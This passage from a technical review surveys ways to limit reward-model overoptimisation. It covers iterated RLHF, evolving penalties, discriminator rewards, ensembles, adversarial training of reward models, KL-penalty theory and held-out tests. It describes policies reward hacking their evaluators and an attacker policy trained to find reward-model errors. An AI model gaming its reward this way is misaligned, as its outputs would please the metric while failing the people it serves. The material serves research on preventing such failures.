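
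The Atari experiments give the best reason to think that the number of comparisons is not the whole explanation. Christiano and colleagues gave the frozen and updated versions nearly equal numbers of comparisons. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiment, the frozen reward model even had an advantage, since it had been trained on all 6,800 comparisons before the new policy took its first step. In both cases, the frozen evaluators lacked labels on the new policy's own behaviour.

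The speech experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. MetricGAN's scoring network receives a true PESQ score for each new output it trains on, whereas Quality-Net receives no more scores once frozen. Nobody gave Quality-Net an equal number of extra scores for other recordings to see whether it would have stayed reliable for longer.

VICE shows that updating an evaluator can help without new human judgements, because it generates the extra labels automatically. However, the updated classifier trains on far more varied failures than the fixed one, which has only failures from a random policy. A fixed classifier trained on failures from many partly trained policies would have been a stronger baseline. In the robot-arm experiment, the questions did add human judgements, and the fixed classifier received no equivalent.

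A cleaner test would start from one partly trained model and one evaluator, and continue training under three conditions. The first would keep the evaluator frozen. The second would update it with a set number of labels on the model's current outputs, and the third with the same number of labels on older outputs. If the second did better than the third, the advantage would have to come from the choice of outputs to label. None of the four lines of work included all three conditions.

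Correct labels were also unusually easy to obtain in most of these experiments, because a program could read the game score or compute PESQ at any time. The updates were therefore accurate, and the researchers could see exactly when the true score began to fall. Language-model researchers create similar conditions when they use a gold reward model instead of human raters.

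## What updating an evaluator costs and where it stops helping

Every update to an evaluator needs outside information about the model's latest outputs, because the evaluator can't correct its mistakes by training on its own scores. The resources needed to get this information vary enormously between tasks.

### Where new labels come from

The program that trains a GAN can label millions of new images without anyone looking at them, because it tracks which ones came from the generator.

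When people are the judges, an output's origin isn't enough to label it. A policy's new answer to a question may be better or worse than its old one, and somebody has to read both to find out. Some tasks fall in between. MetricGAN gets its new labels from a program, and VICE's automatic labels take no labelling effort but are sometimes wrong.

### The predicted gain from several rounds

Developers who depend on human judgement usually update in rounds. They collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, train the policy against it while it stays frozen, and start again. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate what this gains. In a single run, moving the policy a distance $d$ from its starting point raises the gold score by $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. Suppose the developers split the same distance into $k$ equal rounds, with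 a new reward model for each. If every round obeys the formula from its own starting point, it gains

$$\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)$$

and the $k$ rounds together gain

$$R_k(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The rounds therefore add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a single reward model can raise the gold score by at most 1.36, at a distance of 2.72. Covering that distance in two rounds would raise it by 2.30, and in four rounds by 3.24. Doubling the rounds adds the same amount each time, but it also doubles the labelling cost if every round needs equally many comparisons.

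The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, which requires each new reward model to be as reliable near the current policy as the first was near the original. It also assumes that distances add up, so that $k$ moves of length $d/k$ take the policy a distance $d$ from where it began. Gao and colleagues base this second assumption on how the divergence grew in their own runs. They don't know how many rounds it would take for the formula to fail, but it must fail eventually, because $\log k$ grows without limit and the single-run formula is wrong for very short distances.

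Even if both assumptions hold, the extra rounds reduce only the part of the error that $\beta$ describes. The $\alpha$ term is the same for any $k$. Gao and colleagues associate it with noise, which the policy can still select when the reward model is retrained. Retraining also can't fix labels that reward the wrong thing, as in Pong and Breakout.

### Four rounds with language models

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reward model updates instead of extrapolating. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy on a model of human preferences.) A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions,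 the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the labels. They then trained a policy against that reward model for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.

At the start of each round, the researchers had to decide what to carry over from earlier ones.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all of them pooled | Pooling was best |
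| Which reward to use | The latest reward model; the average or minimum of all the models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the policy starts | The original policy; the previous round's policy; a blend of their weights | The original policy was most reliable |

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The most likely reason is the amount of data, since by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the others. A sample drawn from all the rounds but limited to the size of one did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Ensuring that the sample covered every instruction once helped little. Pooling also makes the reward model take longer to train in every round.

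The amount of data can't explain everything, though. The first reward model and the version of the fourth trained only on the latest comparisons had the same number of labels, and each was used to train a policy from the same starting point. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. The fourth model's labels were for responses from a policy that had already been trained against a reward model. This comes close to the equal-label test that the earlier Atari, speech and robot experiments lacked, and it suggests that labels on optimised outputs are more useful than the same number on ordinary ones. The result comes from four random seeds, while most of the other settings had eight.

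Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly. In runs that did this with sampled comparisons, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had lost so much variety that further training had few distinct responses to learn from. Starting from a blend of weights produced steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

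This result fits poorly with the $k$-round formula, which assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy. When the policy restarts every round, any improvement has to come from a better reward model, not from dividing one long move into several short ones. The result isn't a direct test of the formula, because the formula's gain comes from keeping rounds short, and these rounds were long enough for the policy to overoptimise in each.

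Most methods gained little more after three rounds, and every setting still showed some overoptimisation after four. With pooled data and a fresh start each round, the average scores from the reward model and the gold model moved close together, but their distributions still drifted apart in every round once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. When Wolf and colleagues used reward models with 160 million parameters, combining the scores of the models from all rounds came close to matching pooled data by the fourth round. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the gains may level off at a different point for larger ones.

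### Retraining on known exploits

It would take less work to collect the exploits from one training run, correct the reward model once and freeze it again. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, with a 35-billion-parameter policy that replies to counselling patients. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. Training against it encouraged several verbal habits, and by the end about 60 per cent of replies began with "Okay".

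The researchers built about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring reply that had none of the known habits with a reply that had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, rising from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. As before, a policy trained against the new version improved and then declined on MindEval, an outside benchmark, while its reward kept rising. The habits it exploited were mostly new. Pathak and Dufour's face generators likewise replaced old artifacts with new ones in each of five rounds.

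Their own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model frozen and updates a list of penalties alongside it. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can add one description of a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. A second, smaller language model checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

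where $h_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The table gives outside benchmark scores for counselling and for a second policy that wrote short stories.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

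The penalties raised the peak and made the later decline much smaller. Without them, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". The fresh information in the penalties is the opinion of a language model, GLM 5.2, about what counts as a bad habit. GLM 5.2 also graded the counselling results in the table, but a different grader, Kimi-K3, gave the method a similar lead, 4.06 against 3.54 at the end of training. The method can't prevent a habit from appearing, because the language model has to find it in several responses before writing a penalty.

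### Training the policy and the reward model together

Where a program can check at least some answers, a reward model can be updated at every step. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics problems in *Cooper*. Their reward model takes a question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and estimates whether the response is correct. They also used math-verify, a rule-based checker that compares final answers. On a benchmark of maths responses, 96 per cent of those it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of the correct ones, mostly because it failed to extract answers in unusual formats. The responses it accepts are therefore reliable positive examples, but it rejects too many correct ones to be a good judge of every response.

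In each training step, the policy first writes 16 responses to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the policy's weights shift towards the higher-scoring ones. Then the program picks a response that the rule accepts, and an assistant language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. If the rule rejects the rewrite, the reward model is trained to score the original above it. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of problems for two small policies.

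| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.93 | 38.50 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.91 | 24.80 |
| Rule alone | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.02 | 42.69 |

The Qwen policy trained against the frozen reward model collapsed at around step 120, just as its rewards jumped to nearly 1. With updates to the reward model, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference between the two reward models, because the frozen one scored 89.4 per cent on the benchmark and the updated one stayed near 89.7 per cent throughout.

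However, the gain over the rule alone is only about half a percentage point, and the paper does not report repeated training runs. Updating kept the reward model from ruining the policy, but a developer with a working rule could have got nearly all the benefit by using the rule directly. Without such a rule, the method has no source of correct examples.

The reason the updates work is also less obvious than with a GAN. The negative examples are corrupted versions of correct answers, so responses that exploit the reward model never enter its training data as mistakes. Training on the policy's latest correct answers may be enough to lower the scores of everything else, or an exploit may be harder to learn when the scores keep changing. If every response to a problem were an exploit, the rule would accept none of them and the reward model would not be trained on that problem.

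### Discriminators as rewards for images

A discriminator needs no rule, as long as developers have examples worth imitating. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the examples are images from another generator, Qwen-Image, and the policy is Stable Diffusion 3. For each prompt, the policy makes 16 images and the discriminator scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes the images that scored above the group's average more likely. Separately, the discriminator trains to give high scores to the examples and low scores to the policy's images.

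In one version, the reward model starts as PickScore, an existing predictor of human preferences. It stays frozen until the policy's images score higher on average than the reference images. Mao and colleagues consider the reference images better, so they treat this as a sign that the policy is exploiting the reward model, and they update the last two layers of PickScore's image network.

The policy trained against the updated evaluator reached a final PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 reached with a frozen PickScore. Both were well above the original generator's 21.70. Expert judges, however, preferred the updated version's images for quality in 70 per cent of comparisons with the frozen version's. They also found these images more attractive than the original generator's but lower in quality, so updating reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it.

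The other version discards the preference predictor. A frozen general-purpose vision network, DINO, turns each image into features, and a small classifier on top learns to tell reference images from generated ones. The classifier scores both the whole image and randomly chosen patches, and is updated ten times for every policy update. Judges preferred the resulting images to the original generator's in all three categories: attractiveness, quality and match to the prompt. The images also beat those from a policy fine-tuned directly on the reference images, so having good examples doesn't account for the whole gain. Accuracy at rendering requested text rose from 0.59 to 0.69, although the reward didn't measure it.

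### A discriminator that mostly stays frozen

The chord-generating model in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* must accompany a melody without knowing what comes next. Its task reward combines scores from frozen networks, which rate how well the chords fit the melody, with penalties for breaking simple rules. Optimising this reward alone produces harmonious but repetitive chords. One musician complained that an earlier system of this kind "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

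The discriminator's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the probability it assigns to the chords being human-written. If the discriminator learns too quickly, it gives everything the policy plays a $D$ near zero. The reward is then close to zero for every sequence, so it no longer separates the policy's better attempts from its worse ones. To prevent this, the researchers update the discriminator once for every five policy updates during the first 200 policy updates. After that, they update it only when its reward has averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates. A reward of 1 corresponds to $D\approx0.63$, so the discriminator is updated only when it tends to score the policy's chords as somewhat more likely to be human-written than not.

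This schedule leaves the evaluator frozen most of the time. It received only 67 updates over 1,000 policy updates, 27 of them during the last 800 policy updates. The table shows the results on test melodies. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns among the chord sequences.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
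| Imitating the data only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| With discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| With discriminator, its weight doubled | 0.456 | 26.3 |
| Human-written chords | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety and slightly improved harmony. The same pattern held on a collection of melodies the model had never trained on. In live sessions, 12 experienced musicians rated the system faster to adapt and easier to control than the earlier one. The earlier system had also trained on less data, so the table is better evidence for the discriminator's contribution than the ratings are.

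Both the image and the music systems thus limit how often the reward changes. Updating too often gives the policy a moving objective or no useful signal, while updating too rarely gives it time to find and exploit the evaluator's errors, as in Metz and colleagues' experiments with slowly replaced discriminators. The thresholds in these two systems are practical settings and may not suit another task.

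### Forgetting earlier exploits

The same approach can train a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, using only the teacher's written answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Tianzhu Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and used its score as the student's reward. They kept updating the discriminator throughout the student's training. A 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation.

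A discriminator that trains only on the student's newest answers can lose the ability to detect old faults. If the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing questions instead, invented facts disappear from the discriminator's training data, and nothing keeps their scores low if the student returns to them. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) fills half of each discriminator batch with stored comparisons from recent steps, while the student still trains only on fresh answers. This is the same remedy as the stored history of refined images, applied to text.

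The stored comparisons improved results by 1 to 2 percentage points on average across two students and three automatic judges, with the total amount of discriminator training held equal. They also made the discriminator steadier, as its accuracy on the student's latest answers fell below chance only once during training, compared with six times without them.

Memory introduces an error of its own. For a given prompt, the ideal score for answer $y$ is, up to a constant,

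$$r(y)=\log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ is the distribution of the student answers in the discriminator's training data. Say the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, and the student does the reverse. Trained on fresh answers only, the ideal discriminator scores A above B by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If half the data comes from earlier students that gave each answer equally often, the gap shrinks to 2.01. Ma and colleagues regard this as useful damping, because the reward reacts less to one snapshot of the student.

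Suppose the student now catches up and also gives A 80 per cent of the time. It matches the teacher exactly, so the gap should be zero. With the same stored answers, the gap is still 0.77, and the reward pushes the student past the teacher towards giving only A. The error fades as newer comparisons replace the old ones, so a short memory limits it but also loses examples of older exploits sooner. Ma and colleagues prove that stored comparisons make the reward more accurate, but only by assuming that this bias is smaller than the reduction in noise.

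### Resemblance in place of quality

A discriminator's reward also doesn't measure quality, because the log ratio has no term for it. Suppose 90 per cent of the reference answers are mediocre and 10 per cent are excellent, while the policy already gives excellent answers half the time. The ratio is 1.8 for mediocre answers and 0.2 for excellent ones, so the discriminator rewards the policy for getting worse. Once the policy matches the references, every answer scores the same, and the reward no longer favours better answers.

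Mao and colleagues used this property to teach the generator new styles, applying the same procedure with anime or science-fiction pictures as the reference images. The generator would presumably learn the faults of a reference set just as readily, including any in Qwen-Image's pictures. Their method doesn't need many references, since 200 gave about the same similarity to the reference images as 1,000 did. Developers therefore apply their judgement about quality when they choose the references.

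Adding a task reward makes quality count again, but that reward is usually another frozen evaluator. The music system depends on this combination. Its discriminator receives only the chords, so its score can't reflect whether they suit the melody, and the table shows harmony falling when the discriminator's weight doubles. A version that also received the melody did worse on both measures, possibly because it memorised particular melody-chord pairs. The system also still needed its other safeguards. When the researchers removed the rule-based penalties, the policy learned to earn the remaining rewards with sequences that broke the chord format, and the researchers could no longer measure harmony or diversity meaningfully. Restoring just the penalty for invalid sequences was enough to bring back valid chords.

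## Making a fixed evaluator harder to exploit

Developers who can't keep updating an evaluator can train several, called an ensemble, before optimisation starts and combine their scores. The developers hope that if one evaluator overrates an answer, the rest will not.

### Ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of $k$ reward models:

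$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\frac{c}{k}\sum_i (R_i-R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple $c$ of the variance, so disagreement between the models lowers the reward. The table applies all three to invented scores from five reward models, with $c=0.5$.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
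|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Exploits one model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Exploits all five | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under the mean, one large error is enough to put the second answer above the first. The other two rules correct this, but no rule helps with the third answer.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design using open models. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, then trained five reward models with 44 million parameters each on those labels, using a different random seed for each. In a second version, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

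The first experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws. Compared with the average result from a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did with noisy labels.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance in the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5-fold when policies were trained on the mean score, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance rule. This suggests that policies trained on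 the mean were exploiting whichever members overrated their answers, which would explain why the variance rule helps.

Penalising disagreement also has drawbacks. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much pessimism makes good policies look bad, so training avoids them. Disagreement is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that its correlation with a gold score was −0.05 on answers from an ordinary policy and −0.70 on answers designed to exploit a reward model. A disagreement penalty may therefore add little but noise until the policy starts producing unusual answers.

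### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when one of them was used to pick the best of many outputs, reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model scored that output much higher than the others did.

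Ensembles of reward models worked better when the models were pretrained separately. On summaries of Reddit posts chosen by best-of-n, a larger reward model preferred this kind of ensemble's choice to the original policy's summary 90 per cent of the time. The rate was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single model. Few developers can afford several pretraining runs to gain a few points.

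Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared errors and encouraged much the same habits. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the answers in one set of human preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Training for good summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but far from the training data all the members can extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

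Their conclusion is less favourable than Coste and colleagues'. They used human preferences rather than simulated ones, and they also looked for particular habits in the outputs. If a gold reward model had scored lists as highly as the ensemble did, those lists would not have counted as a failure.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of error mathematically in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They assume that each ensemble member is an independent draw from the same training process, and that the policy reaches the optimum for the ensemble's mean under a fixed KL penalty. As the number of members $n$ grows, the policy's average target approaches what it would get from the average of all the reward models the process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many members halve it. A large ensemble therefore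 removes the problem if that average is correct, but if the average is biased, adding members reproduces the bias more exactly.

### Classifiers trained on worst-case images

Another approach is to look for an evaluator's errors while it is still learning. Adversarial training replaces each training image $x$ with the nearby image that the classifier handles worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

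Here $y$ is the correct label, $L_\theta$ is the loss of a classifier with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ is a change of size at most $\varepsilon$. In a linear classifier, this penalises the many tiny weights whose effects an attacker can combine. A weight is worth having only if its pixel usually contributes more to the right answer than the attacker can take away.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used such classifiers to make pictures. For ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50 with $\varepsilon=3$, measured as the straight-line distance between images. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. To make a picture of a given class, they started from a blurry random image with roughly the colours and layout of that class, then took 60 gradient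 steps to raise the class's score, staying within a distance of 40 from the starting image.

The results were recognisable animals and objects, whereas the same kind of search against an ordinary classifier mostly produces patterns and static. The paper shows randomly chosen samples, not the best ones. These results are the clearest evidence that a frozen evaluator can withstand direct optimisation, at least for a while.

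The automatic scores are harder to interpret. On ImageNet the pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, but their FID was much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. On CIFAR-10 their Inception Score was 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22. Santurkar and colleagues plausibly attribute the high ImageNet Inception Score to the pictures being in effect adversarial examples, which often raise the confidence of other classifiers too. The main evidence that the pictures are recognisable is therefore the pictures themselves, which no panel of human judges rated.

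Making the classifier robust lowered its accuracy and required more computation. The ImageNet classifier identified only 45 per cent of images correctly, and training took seven gradient steps to find the worst-case change for each batch before the classifier could learn from it.

Santurkar and colleagues optimised photographs against a simpler classifier for nine groups of animals, allowing 500 steps and a distance of 300, more than eighty times the $\varepsilon$ used in training. The images still came to resemble the chosen group. But the researchers optimised one image at a time from a sensible starting point. A generator trained at length against the same classifier would still be rewarded for producing only the highest-scoring images, and the experiment does not show what those look like.

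A robust classifier can also learn the wrong visible feature. One trained to tell horses from zebras associated horses with blue sky, so an attempt to turn an image of a zebra into one of a horse did not work as intended. Adversarial training stops a classifier from relying on changes too small to notice, but it doesn't stop it from relying on a visible feature such as blue sky.

Later work combined robust classifiers with a generator that restricts the images further. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps. A robust classifier gave better images than an ordinary one.

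### Reward models trained against an attacker

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel brightness can, so Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a reward model's errors. They trained an attacking policy to write answers that one reward model scored above average and a second scored as low as possible. They then paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, automatically labelled the ordinary answers as better, and retrained the first reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

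The attacker was far better than an ordinary policy at finding errors in the reward model. In a simulation with 128 test prompts, an answer counted as a success if the reward model scored it above average and the gold model placed it among the worst 5 per cent. The attacker succeeded on every prompt, while a policy trained against the same reward model for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 1.3 per cent. The attack also worked more than 80 per cent of the time on three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

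Policies could train against the hardened reward models for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. That is a better result than Baldo and colleagues got by retraining on a list of known habits, perhaps because the attacker searched again after the first retraining. However, the method shares a weakness with ensembles, because the attacker is rewarded for disagreement between two models and so is unlikely to produce answers that fool both.

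Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models and search-ranking models with misspellings, word swaps and inserted sentences. Training against one kind of attack often left a model open to others. Combining training methods gave stronger protection, and reward models trained this way reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Tamber and colleagues allowed some attacks up to 512 rounds of edits, because models looked more robust than they were when attackers had fewer.

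### Stopping before the target falls

A developer can also leave the evaluator as it is and optimise less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that does not require measuring the target during training.

The argument is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies give a point $\eta$ in a space with many dimensions, and the points that some policy can reach fill a solid with flat faces. The evaluator's total reward is $\eta\cdot R_1$ and the target is $\eta\cdot R_0$, so each increases steadily along its own reward vector. An optimiser that starts inside the solid moves straight along $R_1$, which also raises the target if $R_0$ is less than 90 degrees from $R_1$. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and move along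 that face, and the target may fall in the new direction.

Suppose the path now makes an angle $\varphi$ with $R_1$, and the developer knows that $R_0$ is within an angle $\theta$ of $R_1$. At worst, $R_0$ is at an angle $\varphi+\theta$ to the path, and the target can fall only if that exceeds 90 degrees. The score rises by $\|R_1\|\cos\varphi$ for each unit of distance, so the optimiser should stop when

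$$\frac{\text{gain in score}}{\text{distance moved}} < \|R_1\|\sin\theta$$

(Strictly, $R_1$ here includes only the directions in which policies can move.) If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, this means stopping once the score rises at less than half its initial rate. If $\theta$ is 10 degrees, training can continue until the rate falls to 17 per cent of its initial value. On a path of steepest ascent the rate never recovers, so there is no reason to continue past that point in the hope that training will become safer.

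Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems such as grid mazes. Without it, the target rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 trials. The rule prevented all of these falls, but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of problem. It loses this reward because it has to prevent a fall for every target within the angle $\theta$, even though most trials needed no protection.

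Applying the rule to a large model would be difficult. Someone has to estimate $\theta$, probably from expensive judgements of the true reward, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too small. The list of action frequencies is also far too long to compute exactly.

### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty needs no estimate of the angle, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage from an evaluator's errors can grow exponentially as the penalty weight $\lambda$ decreases. If the evaluator overrates an output by one point, that output's probability relative to correctly scored outputs becomes 2.7 times what it should be when $\lambda=1$, and about 22,000 times when $\lambda=0.1$.

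For some kinds of evaluator error, no limit on KL divergence from the original policy, however small, rules out exploitation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed and the target is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score, an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original, and practically no gain on the target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

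For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1. A policy could behave like the original, except that it produces outputs with errors above $t$ with probability $10/t$. The average error among those outputs is $1.5t$, so they add 15 to the average score whatever $t$ is.

| Threshold $t$ | Original probability of a larger error | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
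|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.000001 | 15 | 0.00003 |

In the last row, all but one in a million outputs come from the original distribution, so the average target hardly changes. Replacing 10 with 1,000 would raise the score by 1,500, and a high enough threshold would still make the divergence negligible.

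If the errors are light-tailed, raising their average by a large amount requires a large KL divergence. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 takes at least $15^2/2 = 112.5$ nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the average target value grow without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target is also light-tailed and has no upper limit.

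Tests of two open reward models found no clear sign of heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 responses from a language model looked roughly normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The tests also included a gradient-based search for text with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward for 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

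If the tails are light, overoptimisation must have another cause, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on true quality. In their example, the error averages zero at every quality level, but only mediocre outputs have any error. If those errors vary more widely than true quality does, nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs. More selection then stops improving true quality, even though no tail is heavy.

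Capping the score rules out the heavy-tailed failure but not overoptimisation in general. All the scores in Gans's three-output example lie between 0 and 1, yet strong optimisation still leads to the worst output. A cap can also hide real differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a share-trading model's reward treated all losses beyond some size alike, the model would have no incentive to avoid a very large loss.

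### Tests kept out of training

A developer can set one evaluator aside during training and use it only to accept or reject the finished model. Let $g$ be the chance that a finished model is sound, $a$ the chance that a sound model passes the test, and $b$ the chance that a flawed one does. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{g\,a}{g\,a+(1-g)\,b}$$

Suppose half of all models are sound, and the test passes 95 per cent of sound models and a fraction $b$ = 10 per cent of flawed ones. A model that passes then has about a 90 per cent chance of being sound. Training on the same test raises $b$, because it favours whatever passes, including flaws that the test misses. If flawed models also learn to pass 95 per cent of the time, a model that passes has only a 50 per cent chance of being sound, the same as before the test. Using the test only to reject models sends no gradient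 back to them, so $b$ stays at 10 per cent.

A developer whose model fails may train another. If each attempt independently has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, the first model to pass is still sound with a probability of 90 per cent, however many attempts it took. But models from the same training method tend to have the same flaws. At the opposite extreme, a method produces either only sound models or only flawed ones, with equal probability, and the developer retrains until one passes.

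| Attempts allowed | Chance that a flawed method gets a pass | Probability that a passing model is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

These figures assume that nobody takes the failures into account. Someone who knew that the first attempt had failed and the second had passed would put the probability at only 35 per cent. A full record of failed attempts therefore preserves much of the test's value.

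Developers usually change the data or settings between runs and keep whatever improves the result, which turns the test into a slow training signal. This signal is much weaker than a gradient. Keeping the best of 20 finished models amounts to about 2 nats of selection among models, while a training run can adjust every weight thousands of times.

The test must also make different mistakes from the training evaluator. Pathak and Dufour found that the architecture of a held-out classifier matters, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator's training data matters too. They checked their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble, and with a general language model that had not learned from those preferences. The check with the general language model revealed more reward hacking.

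### Random and hidden tests

A test can influence training even if the developer never runs it, because a developer who knows what the test covers can prepare for those tasks and neglect others. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. An outside evaluator knows some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer, who may know others, chooses the model with the best expected score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on any task left out of it.

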